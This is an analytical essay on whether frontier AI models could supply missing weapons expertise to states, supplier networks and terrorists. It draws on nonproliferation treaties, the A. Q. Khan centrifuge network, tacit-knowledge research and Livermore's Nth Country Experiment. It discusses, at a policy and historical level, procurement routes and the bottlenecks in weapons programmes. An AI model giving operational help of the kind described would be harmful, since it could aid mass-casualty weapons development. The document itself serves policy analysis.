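# Frontier AI and the spread of weapons expertise to proliferators and terrorist groups

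## What the concern is, and the terms it uses

Governments group nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as weapons of mass destruction. Proliferation is the spread of these weapons, or of the means to make them, to states and groups that lacked them. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Nine states have them, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) attributes the small number to treaties and inspections. These worked as well as they did because fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb) is hard to get and the plants that make it are hard to hide.

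A shortage of skilled people has also held proliferators back. A government that wants a weapon has to employ scientists, engineers, technicians and managers, some with rare experience. A terrorist group has to find such people among its recruits or do without. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, might change this. The concern is that a model could do some of the missing experts' work, and that models will spread beyond their developers' control. In the version involving China, the United States shares advanced AI with China, or Chinese firms copy it or build their own, and the capability then passes to third parties, much as nuclear technology spread from Pakistan through the network of the metallurgist A. Q. Khan.

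### The argument in four premises

1. Weapons programmes need experts who are scarce, and the scarcity has held some would-be proliferators back.
2. AI can do part of those experts' work.
3. A model that one state builds, buys, copies or steals can go on to reach others.
4. Some of those others are hard to deter.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true, and they need different kinds of evidence. The record of past programmes shows how much the experts mattered. Experiments can measure how much better people do with AI than without it. Whether models spread depends on companies, software and borders. Whether a group is hard to deter depends on what it wants and what it stands to lose.

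The argument also relies on an unstated condition, that AI help changes the outcome only where missing expertise is holding a programme up. Expert help in physics, whether from a person or an AI, brings a group with no fissile material no nearer to a bomb. The argument is therefore weaker for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, points out that nuclear work depends on rare material, large plants and closely regulated supply chains. Biological work, by contrast, shares many of its tools with an ordinary and fast-growing biotechnology industry.

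The fourth premise draws heavily on *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They think superpowers can restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, which influences a government's intentions. They doubt that threats would deter terrorists, so they want to limit terrorists' capabilities instead, by tracking advanced chips, guarding the most capable models against theft and having AI companies block misuse. Their term "rogue actors" covers both terrorist groups and small pariah states. This pairing is questionable because a pariah state has territory and leaders with much to lose, so the premise is easiest to defend when applied to terrorists.

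### What the AI terms mean

"Frontier" is a relative term, because the most advanced models are soon surpassed and become cheap. Current frontier models can write and debug software, search the web, operate other programs and plan long pieces of work, according to Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*. They are general-purpose, meaning that the same model can help with a tax form and with organic chemistry. Allison and Herzog see this generality as part of the problem. No company would profit from building a model for weapons designers, but companies do profit from models that are good at mathematics, coding and science, and some of that ability also applies to weapons design.

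Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Software uses these numbers to compute an answer to a user's question, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most users of a commercial chatbot never get the weights. They send their questions to the developer's computers, which lets the developer apply safeguards. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, check who holds an account, and close accounts.

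An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Such models make weapons control harder because, as Pan and Cheng (2025) explain in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, once a capable model runs on a user's own machine, nobody else can see misuse or enforce the model's refusals. The user can also retrain the model for a particular task, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that now release capable open-weight models. Some of a model's abilities can also spread without its weights through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

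Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they have. If 30 out of 100 novices finish a laboratory exercise with textbooks and a search engine, and 36 out of 100 finish it when they also have an AI model, the uplift is six percentage points, however well the model does on a written exam. Bajema and Zarka use the word only for help to the less skilled, and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI lets experts do something they could not do before. Both are uplift in the broader sense, but help for novices could increase the number of actors who can attempt a weapon, while help for experts could improve what an existing programme produces.

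A narrower term, "malicious uplift", comes from Kyle Chan in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue. Chan uses it to mean the amplification of harmful capabilities for individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations. Qi Haotian, replying from the Chinese side, measures uplift against an actor's existing skills and adds that the capability alone is a poor guide to the danger. AI-assisted biological design worries Qi most where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily.

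### Four inputs, and the rules that control them

A weapons programme needs materials, equipment (including the buildings that house it), expertise and intent, meaning a decision to build or use the weapon. Bajema and Zarka treat intent separately because writers on AI tend to leave it out. In their view, greater capability does not by itself produce a weapon, and intent and capability have rarely come together.

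The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, addresses intent through promises. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five nuclear-armed states it recognises, including China and the United States, promise not to give such weapons to anyone or help other states make them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the promises by tracking materials. Under the agency's safeguards, they visit civilian nuclear sites, install seals and cameras, and review operating records. This system largely missed a big secret programme in Iraq, discovered in 1991, because inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared. The Additional Protocol, created in response, gives the agency wider access in states that accept it. Allison and Herzog explain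 that the system still centres on material because enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or leave detectable emissions, whereas the last steps of building a weapon can take place in a small laboratory.

Chemical weapons have their own convention and inspectorate, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Michael O'Hanlon, another of the Brookings contributors, attributes this to the lack of anything large and distinctive to inspect, because biological laboratories and computers look much like other buildings and computers.

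Controls on equipment come mainly from the supplier groups, informal clubs of exporting states that agree on lists of sensitive goods and require licences for their sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps one list of specifically nuclear items and another of dual-use goods, which also have civilian uses. The Australia Group keeps similar lists for chemical and biological goods. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not the Australia Group. Each member applies the lists through its own export law, and they are not binding under international law.

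These arrangements mostly address states. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, deals with non-state actors, meaning groups or individuals who act without a state's authority. It invokes Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the basis for binding measures. In the passage Pan and Cheng quote, it directs that all states "shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against proliferation by such actors. These laws must also cover people who assist or finance them.

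Zheng Lefeng, also writing for Brookings, thinks the nuclear rules constrained terrorists, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty is chiefly about governments. Critical materials were tightly controlled, states had to police the firms and people on their territory, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng does not expect the same approach to work for AI, which is cheap, thoroughly commercial and already in civilian hands worldwide.

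Existing rules control expertise less than any other input to a weapons program. Export lists do cover technical data and assistance, but customs officers can't inspect what an engineer knows the way they inspect a shipment. Much of the limit on the spread of expertise has come from its scarcity. If AI makes expertise less scarce, few existing rules would limit its spread. Pan and Cheng note that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models, even those that might serve as proliferation tools. They want governments to affirm that Resolution 1540 extends to the risks from AI, which suggests that applying it to model weights is not yet settled practice.

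### Three possible recipients

A state with a weapons programme has money, territory and usually trained scientists. It may lack particular specialists, and it is often short of time and secrecy, because other governments may find the programme and attack it, as Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed expected well-resourced states to gain the most from AI. Such states can pay for computing power, collect specialised or classified data and build a model for one purpose, while poorer actors must use what is on the market. The experts also saw obstacles within states, because people who can build advanced AI rarely work in the same institutions as people who know nuclear engineering or chemistry, and bureaucracies are slow to bring them together.

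A supplier network consists of people and firms that sell weapons technology across borders outside official control. It may be motivated only by money, with no wish to use the weapon. It has contacts, goods and customers, but it probably lacks staff to support the goods after the sale. A buyer with a shipment of parts still needs someone to explain how they fit together and why they keep failing. A model that could do so would make the parts more useful and the seller's shortage of engineers less of a constraint. This is an inference from the nature of the business. Bajema and Zarka foresee AI helping with covert sourcing, but writing on AI and proliferation deals much more with states and terrorists than with middlemen.

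A terrorist group lacks nearly everything it would need, including materials, equipment, a safe place to work and people who have done the work before. It may also lack the intent. Conventional weapons are easier to get and to control, and few non-state groups have gone from interest in biological weapons to action. According to Bajema and Zarka, AI mainly helps such a group find and understand open information more quickly. Public models sometimes give false answers in a confident tone, and noticing the errors takes some knowledge of the field. Many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that anyone who needs AI for the basic technical questions could put the answers into practice.

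So the recipients who are hardest to deter also have the fewest resources to combine with the expertise. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because a group needs far less for some chemical or biological attacks than for a nuclear weapon, and it may have a patron. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* describes both Iran and its proxies as users of open-weight models, which suggests that a state and its clients can be hard to separate.

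### Who holds the view, and who doubts it

Allison and Herzog hold a strong form of the concern for nuclear weapons. In their worst case, frontier systems rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. On the biological side, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to write down, as a barrier to novices. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes now regard a major AI-enabled biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several developers have added restrictions because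 they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. This does not show that the models do help, but developers have reason to be careful when they cannot rule it out.

The main sceptics, Bajema and Zarka, call the effect of AI on these weapons evolutionary and "not yet revolutionary", because materials, facilities and practical skill are still as hard to acquire as before. They acknowledge that this judgement could soon be out of date. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts the concern about nuclear weapons for a different reason: states have often struggled to absorb complicated new technology into their weapons programmes, and they may struggle with AI too. Allison and Herzog reply that earlier technologies were unfamiliar hardware, whereas commercial AI is so common that most governments will already have people who know how to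 use it.

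## The Khan network and the onward spread of nuclear technology

Abdul Qadeer Khan took European uranium-enrichment designs home to Pakistan in 1975 and helped the country build a bomb. He later ran a network that sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His career is the main precedent for the idea that a weapons technology will spread once one country has it. The three buyers got very different results from similar goods, so the case is also useful for judging what experts contribute.

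Khan took and sold mostly gas centrifuge technology. A uranium bomb needs uranium with a much higher proportion of one isotope than natural uranium contains. Centrifuges raise that proportion by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and a plant that supplies a weapons programme needs thousands of them. Centrifuge plants suit a secret weapons programme because they can be small, use fairly little power and give off few signs that outsiders can detect.

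### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, appears to have decided on a weapons programme in 1972, the year after Pakistan lost a war with India. Khan was working in those years at a plant in Almelo, the Netherlands, owned by the European enrichment company Urenco. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004), an early scholarly account of the network, says he took design information and lists of the plant's component suppliers when he left in 1975. In 1979 the *Washington Post* reported that he had left with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant" (quoted in Mian, 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*).

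With the lists, Pakistan knew whom to buy from. It smuggled goods from several Western countries, and between 1977 and 1980 it acquired from West Germany an entire plant for making the gas that centrifuges use. Even with stolen designs, foreign suppliers and a state budget, it seems to have begun producing highly enriched uranium only in 1985 or 1986, about ten years after the work began.

Pakistan was one of many countries to seek nuclear technology abroad. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) reports that at least a dozen countries have sought it secretly, and that every country that has developed nuclear weapons used technology obtained elsewhere. Mark Fitzpatrick added that much of this trade goes through gaps in export controls without breaking any explicit law. He also edited *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a dossier on Khan from the International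 Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London.

### China's reported help to Pakistan

The fullest account of China's role comes from Khan. The *Washington Post* obtained it, and Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) summarises it. According to Khan, Bhutto and Mao Zedong agreed on the terms of an exchange in 1976. That September, Khan travelled to Beijing with Pakistan's delegation to Mao's funeral and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the enrichment technology he had stolen. Pakistanis later helped China build an enrichment plant. In return, China sent uranium gas, and eventually a nuclear weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. The Daily Beast's *Pakistan's Dirty Nuclear Secret* (2009) adds that China had already tested the weapon.

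If Khan was truthful, China received European technology through Pakistan before he passed Chinese technology to anyone. But he had a motive to present his dealings as state policy, and other evidence supports some parts of his story better than others.

American files support the claim that China cooperated with Pakistan. State Department analysts concluded in 1983 that China was helping Pakistan produce bomb material and possibly design a weapon. Pakistan Today's *China provided nuclear weapons designs to Pakistan* reports that a CIA estimate, released decades later, described a verbal promise of help in 1974 and a "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976. The CIA also raised the possibility that China had handed over a fairly complete package of proven design information. According to Rediff's *China gave Pakistan nuclear weapon design?* (2013), American intelligence thought Pakistan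 might be a special case because of its long alliance with China.

China did not admit any of this. In 1982 its diplomats told the Americans that China would not help any country develop nuclear weapons, but they would not give a clear answer about Pakistan. American and British intelligence later found Chinese-language material among the weapon documents that Libya had received from Pakistan. The National Security Archive (2004), which collects declassified American records, regards this as the first conclusive link between China and Pakistan's weapons programme. The claim that China gave Pakistan a weapon design is therefore well supported. It is less certain that China also supplied uranium, and Braun and Chyba mention an American official who called that transfer unconfirmed.

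China was arming Pakistan against India, and Khan's network sold the design to Libya. Technology can therefore reach terrorists or distant governments even if China does not want them to have it, provided the first recipient is careless or willing to sell. A recipient may also break its promises to the supplier. Pakistan had apparently done so in the 1960s, when, according to National Security Archive records, its military gave China access to American F-104 fighter aircraft in breach of the terms on which the United States had supplied them.

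In the mid-1990s, after China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for use in centrifuges. The National Security Archive suggests that Beijing may not have controlled the sale, because its growing market economy had become hard to supervise.

The United States knew enough about Pakistan's nuclear programme to object, but it had other priorities. President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan over the programme in 1977 and again in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, he waived the sanctions as long as Pakistan did not test a weapon. The Reagan administration continued to overlook the programme while sending aid to Afghan rebels through Pakistan.

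### From buying to selling

Khan's sales business grew out of Pakistan's buying operation, according to a thesis by Christopher Clary described in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*. People who knew where to order parts for Pakistan could order them for someone else. Clary considers the network the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever, because supplier contacts, material, enrichment technology and warhead designs had all escaped state oversight.

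The network sold designs, components, some finished machines, introductions to manufacturers, and advice. Many members were European engineers Khan had known from firms that served Urenco. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled money and shipping. A factory in Malaysia made components, and the network hid their destination by sending them through Dubai. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a reconstruction of Libya's programme for the agency's governing board, lists 13 countries whose firms or individuals were involved in making or shipping the goods for Libya, although the centrifuge know-how all came from one source.

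The extent of the Pakistani government's involvement is still disputed. Pakistani officials maintained that individuals had acted privately, but Khan alleged that military officers knew. Braun and Chyba found it surprising that a laboratory chief could have made such large deals with North Korea on his own, but also saw problems with the view that the whole state was behind him.

### What Iran and North Korea received

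Iran's purchases are fairly well documented. Tahir admitted selling Iran two containers of surplus Pakistani centrifuge equipment in 1994 and 1995 for $3 million. Inspectors later found traces of highly enriched uranium at Iranian sites. Iran said the traces had arrived on equipment bought abroad, thereby conceding that it had received foreign help, but it denied having a weapons programme.

With these parts and others, Iran could reportedly assemble 500 working centrifuges by 1995. In February 2003 it told the IAEA that it had installed more than 100 of the 1,000 machines planned for a pilot plant at Natanz, and that a larger plant there would hold more than 50,000. A test group of ten machines began running that August. Iran's progress was slow, but besides importing the technology, it had made centrifuges at a military site and was working on a newer model.

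Transfers to North Korea are the hardest to establish. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and American officials named Pakistan as a supplier. Pakistan and North Korea both denied the trade. In February 2004 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, still said that its investigation had found transfers only to Iran and Libya. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, he admitted in his September 2006 memoirs that North Korea had also received nuclear technology, which he believed included some of Pakistan's most advanced centrifuges.

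The transfer is therefore established, but its size is uncertain. One press report described a complete set of designs for a centrifuge's rotor, the part that spins. Another, from Japan, described shipments of 2,000 to 3,000 rotors. A Pakistani official reportedly described orders for older components between 1997 and 2000. It is also unclear whether North Korea got the weapon design that Libya received, although a CIA assessment reported in the press suggested that it had.

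Many analysts think Pakistan traded centrifuge technology for North Korean missiles. Pakistan wanted missiles that could reach deep into India, and its Ghauri missile is based on North Korea's Nodong. It was also short of money, with foreign reserves in 1996 that covered about three weeks of imports. North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in a 1994 agreement with the United States, so it had reason to want a second route to a bomb. Khan ran the laboratory that worked on both the Ghauri and the centrifuges, and he apparently visited North Korea 13 times.

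Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid for everything "with money". He had an interest in saying so, since a barter deal would implicate the state and might bring American sanctions. But a Pakistani investigation in 2000 reportedly found large sums in the personal bank accounts of scientists at Khan's laboratory, which fits his version better than barter. Both explanations could be partly true, with Khan adding private sales to an official missile deal. The public evidence makes barter plausible but does not prove it.

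North Korea also sought centrifuge materials itself. Its agents ordered metal tubes from a German company, apparently enough for about 4,000 centrifuges, and the papers listed a Chinese aircraft firm as the destination. Authorities stopped the shipment in Egypt. In 2006 few observers thought North Korea had a working enrichment plant, but in November 2010 it showed a hall of centrifuges to visiting American specialists, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

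### Libya and the *BBC China*

Libya told the IAEA that Khan first offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984. A senior official heard him explain what the work would require, and Libya turned him down because it lacked the skilled people and industrial capacity.

Libya tried again between 1989 and 1991, when it paid for designs and parts but decided they had not been worth the price. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. The IAEA's interviews with Iranian scientists indicate that some of it went to Iran instead.

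In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200 from the network. It completed its first successful test of a single machine in October 2000. It then began linking machines into groups, but had not finished any group by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Meanwhile it ordered 5,000 centrifuges of a newer type and later raised the order to 10,000. Large deliveries of components started in December 2002, but the rotating parts never came. The network also supplied about two tonnes of uranium gas, which Libya said it never enriched. Braun and Chyba report an estimate that Libya's purchases brought the network about $100 million.

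In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya also received documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign of work based on them and judged that Libya lacked the ability to design or make weapon components.

Libya approached Britain in March 2003, hoping to escape sanctions. That October, authorities intercepted the German-owned ship *BBC China* at Taranto in Italy, carrying parts for several thousand centrifuges to Libya. On 19 December Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme and agreed to let inspectors in. The interception provided strong evidence against the Khan network, but it did not start Libya's change of course. The authorities also missed motors and electrical equipment from Turkey, which nobody discovered until the ship docked in Tripoli in March 2004.

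Khan confessed publicly in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him at once, and Khan never stood trial. The IISS dossier identified about 40 associates, of whom only a few were in prison by 2007, as Agence France-Presse reported. Investigators were confident that none of the known members was still in the business, but less sure about people they had not identified. An unnamed European intelligence agency, however, judged that remnants of the network were still trading and that even larger networks existed, according to RUSI's *The nuclear black market*.

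### Why the buyers' results differed

In Iran and North Korea, Khan's goods went to organisations whose engineers could copy parts, replace them and solve some problems without him. North Korea had built a reactor from published information on a British design. It had also bought a few Soviet missiles from Egypt in the late 1970s, taken them apart to learn how to make them, and become a major missile exporter. Iran had a broad nuclear programme spread over many sites.

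Libya had tried for more than a decade to build such an organisation and failed. A foreign centrifuge expert worked with its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they never produced an operating machine. In 1986 Libya bought a Japanese-made plant for processing uranium and assembled part of it, but never ran it. It also acquired detailed designs for several other nuclear facilities, apparently with core parts missing, and built none of them.

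Libya's difficulties were partly due to factors other than a shortage of skill. The embargo interrupted deliveries, the newer centrifuges arrived incomplete, and the programme ended only a year after the large shipments began. Much of this account also relies on Libya's own statements, which the IAEA often calls "not inconsistent" with its findings. The agency reserves that phrase for cases where it lacks the information to confirm a statement.

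Still, Libya took about three years to get one centrifuge through a test, even though the network had delivered 20 already assembled. Missing parts cannot explain that delay. Libya more likely lacked the supporting industry and people who could install, adjust and repair the machines. Later studies of weapons programmes explain why such skill is hard to pass on in writing.

Libya turned down Khan's first offer partly because it lacked skilled people, so an AI model that seemed to supply their knowledge might have led it to start sooner. But Libya already had an expert on hand for about a decade and made no progress. It lacked more than advice, so a model that only gave advice might have left it with many of the same difficulties.

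### Braun and Chyba's proliferation rings

Soon after Libya's disclosures, Braun and Chyba distinguished two kinds of supplier. First-tier suppliers are states in the formal groups of nuclear exporters, and companies in those states. Second-tier suppliers are states outside those groups, and private sellers based there. When developing countries with different strengths trade among themselves, they form what Braun and Chyba called a proliferation ring. Pakistan was the centre of a centrifuge ring and North Korea the centre of a missile ring, and the exchange between the two countries joined the rings.

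Braun and Chyba worried mainly that countries trading nuclear and missile technology with one another would stop needing the established exporters. If one country can make centrifuges, another missiles and a third specialised parts, export controls in Europe and America will become much less effective. Each country also saves money and time by buying what another has already developed. Braun and Chyba thought North Korea might need only half as long as Pakistan to produce highly enriched uranium. They relied on a CIA estimate that North Korea had begun in 2000 and could have a plant fully running by the middle of the decade.

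The later evidence is less alarming. North Korea got its centrifuges, but not clearly faster than Pakistan, which took ten years. North Korea's programme began in 2000 and was on display in 2010, although a hidden plant may have run earlier. The rings also still relied on established suppliers. North Korea looked for its tubes in Germany, and the firms and individuals behind Libya's order worked in countries such as Switzerland, Italy and Japan, as well as Malaysia and Pakistan. Export controls could still catch shipments, even if late.

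Braun and Chyba were right, however, that the first recipient of nuclear technology can become a supplier. Pakistan began as a buyer, and North Korea was at different times a buyer, a seller and a supplier to Khan's customers. Braun and Chyba also expected this trade to raise the risk that terrorists would obtain nuclear technology. Khan's network shows that the technology can escape its first owner's control, but its known customers were all governments, so it gives no example of a terrorist group obtaining and using the technology.

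### How far the comparison with AI holds

Khan's designs were easy to copy. By the time the IAEA investigated, much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, including material on weapon design. The agency took Libya's weapon documents out of the country and sealed them, but members of the network held similar information on computers. Braun and Chyba repeat an analyst's description of the Libyan plans as "copies of copies of copies". Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over* (2004) reported that, in August 2004, inspectors still needed to verify that Libya had not passed the design on.

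Model weights are as hard to recall as those files. They are also more complete than a blueprint, because a centrifuge drawing is useless until someone builds the centrifuge. Getting an open-weight model also requires no thief, front company or ship. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after announcing it. By independent measures, the model was within one generation of the leading American models.

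Khan's hardware was much harder to move. Equipment held in Dubai could go to Libya or Iran but not both, so another customer required another production run. Centrifuges also break, and a buyer without its own factory has to return to the seller for spare parts. Each new order gives investigators another chance to notice the trade. An AI model's weights do not wear out, although the computers that run them do. A model several years old will also be far behind the newest ones.

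Khan's trade involved heavy goods and a limited number of people, so governments could stop much of it by seizing a ship's cargo, closing a workshop or arresting a middleman. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares the chips needed for advanced models with the plants that make bomb material, and notes that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing supply. But restricting chips may not contain a finished model, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

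Arrests would also achieve less. Prosecutors could charge someone who stole a company's model weights or smuggled chips, but not a developer that lawfully published a model, and users who download it would not need a middleman. Even in Khan's network, where there were people to arrest, most of the known members stayed out of prison.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to nuclear comparisons in general because they encourage false hopes of controlling how models spread. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly objects that nuclear controls rely on a sharp line between civil and military programmes, which AI lacks. Khan's record only partly supports the first objection, since controls on hardware did obstruct his customers. Controls on information largely failed, however, and a model is more like information than hardware.

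## Why weapons programmes have depended on experts

Libya struggled with Khan's centrifuges partly because it lacked practical skill that nobody had written down, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. Scholars disagree about how much of it a weapon requires, and the answer affects how much written advice, including from AI models, could help a proliferator.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, following the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, defines explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send. Tacit knowledge is what they have not put into words, and perhaps cannot.

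Much scientific work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot get from written instructions alone. Ernest Lawrence invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, at Berkeley, and his group published many papers about it. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, reports that other laboratories often could not build one until they hired somebody who had worked at Berkeley. But the need for such skill can shrink. A common method of copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands", and laboratories now buy a machine that does the job. The skills that weapons programmes struggle to find today may therefore differ from those they lacked in 1945.

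### MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons, and that people can therefore lose the ability to make them. They drew on the history of the first bomb, interviews with American weapons designers, and the record of later programmes. The version in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* gives the details.

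In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of a bomb. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the necessary nuclear physics was already known when the laboratory opened. Many of the extra people worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

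The interviews described weapons design in the late 1980s. By then the laboratories had put as much of their knowledge as they could into computer programs, some a million lines long. Designers said the programs still left out important physics, and they counted a prediction as good if a test came within 25 per cent of it. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook on the subject and given up. A new recruit with the right scientific background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

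Weapons designers' judgement was partly collective, since senior designers reviewed the proposals of junior ones. Factories also asked the laboratories to assess scratched or nicked parts. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had to decide whether the flaws mattered, and handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and saying that good judgement came from tests helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi noticed this, and found that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Larger, cruder weapons allow more error, and it is less clear that designing them requires such judgement.

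The best evidence that nuclear weapons programmes have depended on experts comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of it from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviets, yet its copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. When the head of the design team asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain started with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory. It planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon itself, and the intended copy had taken five years and differed from the original.

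China took about nine years. Pakistan, even with China's design, reportedly needed several years to master part of it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had money, computers, a thorough collection of published research and much equipment from Western firms. According to one assessment that MacKenzie quotes, its weak point was its "lack of skilled personnel". By 1991 its designers had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but had not settled on one they could build.

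The durations are weaker evidence than they seem, because every one of these countries also had to produce its own fissile material, which usually took far more people and money than the design did. No one knows how long the design would have taken alone. Governments also differed in how urgently they wanted a bomb and what they would spend on it. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every country's first test succeeded, which counts against a strong version of the argument. The failures they describe were at Livermore, whose staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, were still embarrassments, though Livermore had deliberately tried something new.

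### Whether the skill can be lost

If tacit knowledge exists only in people, it disappears when they retire without successors. A country that gave up nuclear weapons for a generation would have to reinvent much of the craft, even with complete archives. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared this to friction because it would slow a return to nuclear weapons and give other governments time to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

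Mackenzie and Spinardi qualified their claim by noting that anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible, which the wartime scientists did not. Some of the skills also survive in nuclear power, conventional explosives and other industries. A government in a hurry might take short cuts that the established programmes had no reason to take, because they all wanted more than a crude first weapon. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they said that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device put together fairly quickly, and that South Africa had to some extent done this.

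The United States inadvertently tested part of the claim when it stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, told Slate (*When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*) that the working designers who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus". Most of them could have retired the next day. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, the laboratories used supercomputers and smaller experiments to train a new generation, although senior managers still say that confidence in the weapons depends on expert judgement. But this was a rich country maintaining weapons it already had, and a new programme has no older colleagues to learn from.

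### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory set out to test what an "Nth country", the analysts' term for whichever state would get the bomb next, could do with only published information. The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to records released by the National Security Archive (2025), their task was to produce a "credible" design for a weapon that, built in small numbers, would noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations.

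The three could use libraries and ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but had to avoid classified material. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer might give something away through a facial expression. This sensible precaution also lends slight support to MacKenzie and Spinardi, since it was based on the assumption that a novice could learn from an expert's reactions.

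The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. It lasted until the spring of 1967, although the team counted only about three person-years of labour. The physicists chose the more difficult of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about speed. After their last briefing at Livermore, the physicists learned that their weapon, if built, would have had an explosive force of the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb.

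Censors removed the main conclusions, the bibliography and most of the design from the declassified summary report. In the remaining text, the team calls its final design credible without a test, but says it saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. A State Department notice described the result as a workable design by three young physicists working part-time.

Nobody built the weapon, so the team did not have to make or buy fissile material, machine parts or find out why a component kept failing. Those tasks had expanded Los Alamos and delayed the Soviet and British copies. The report's estimate for an imaginary Nth country included a $60 million production plant with several hundred employees. Livermore had also chosen unusually able people. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, the report's editor, suggested not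 and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

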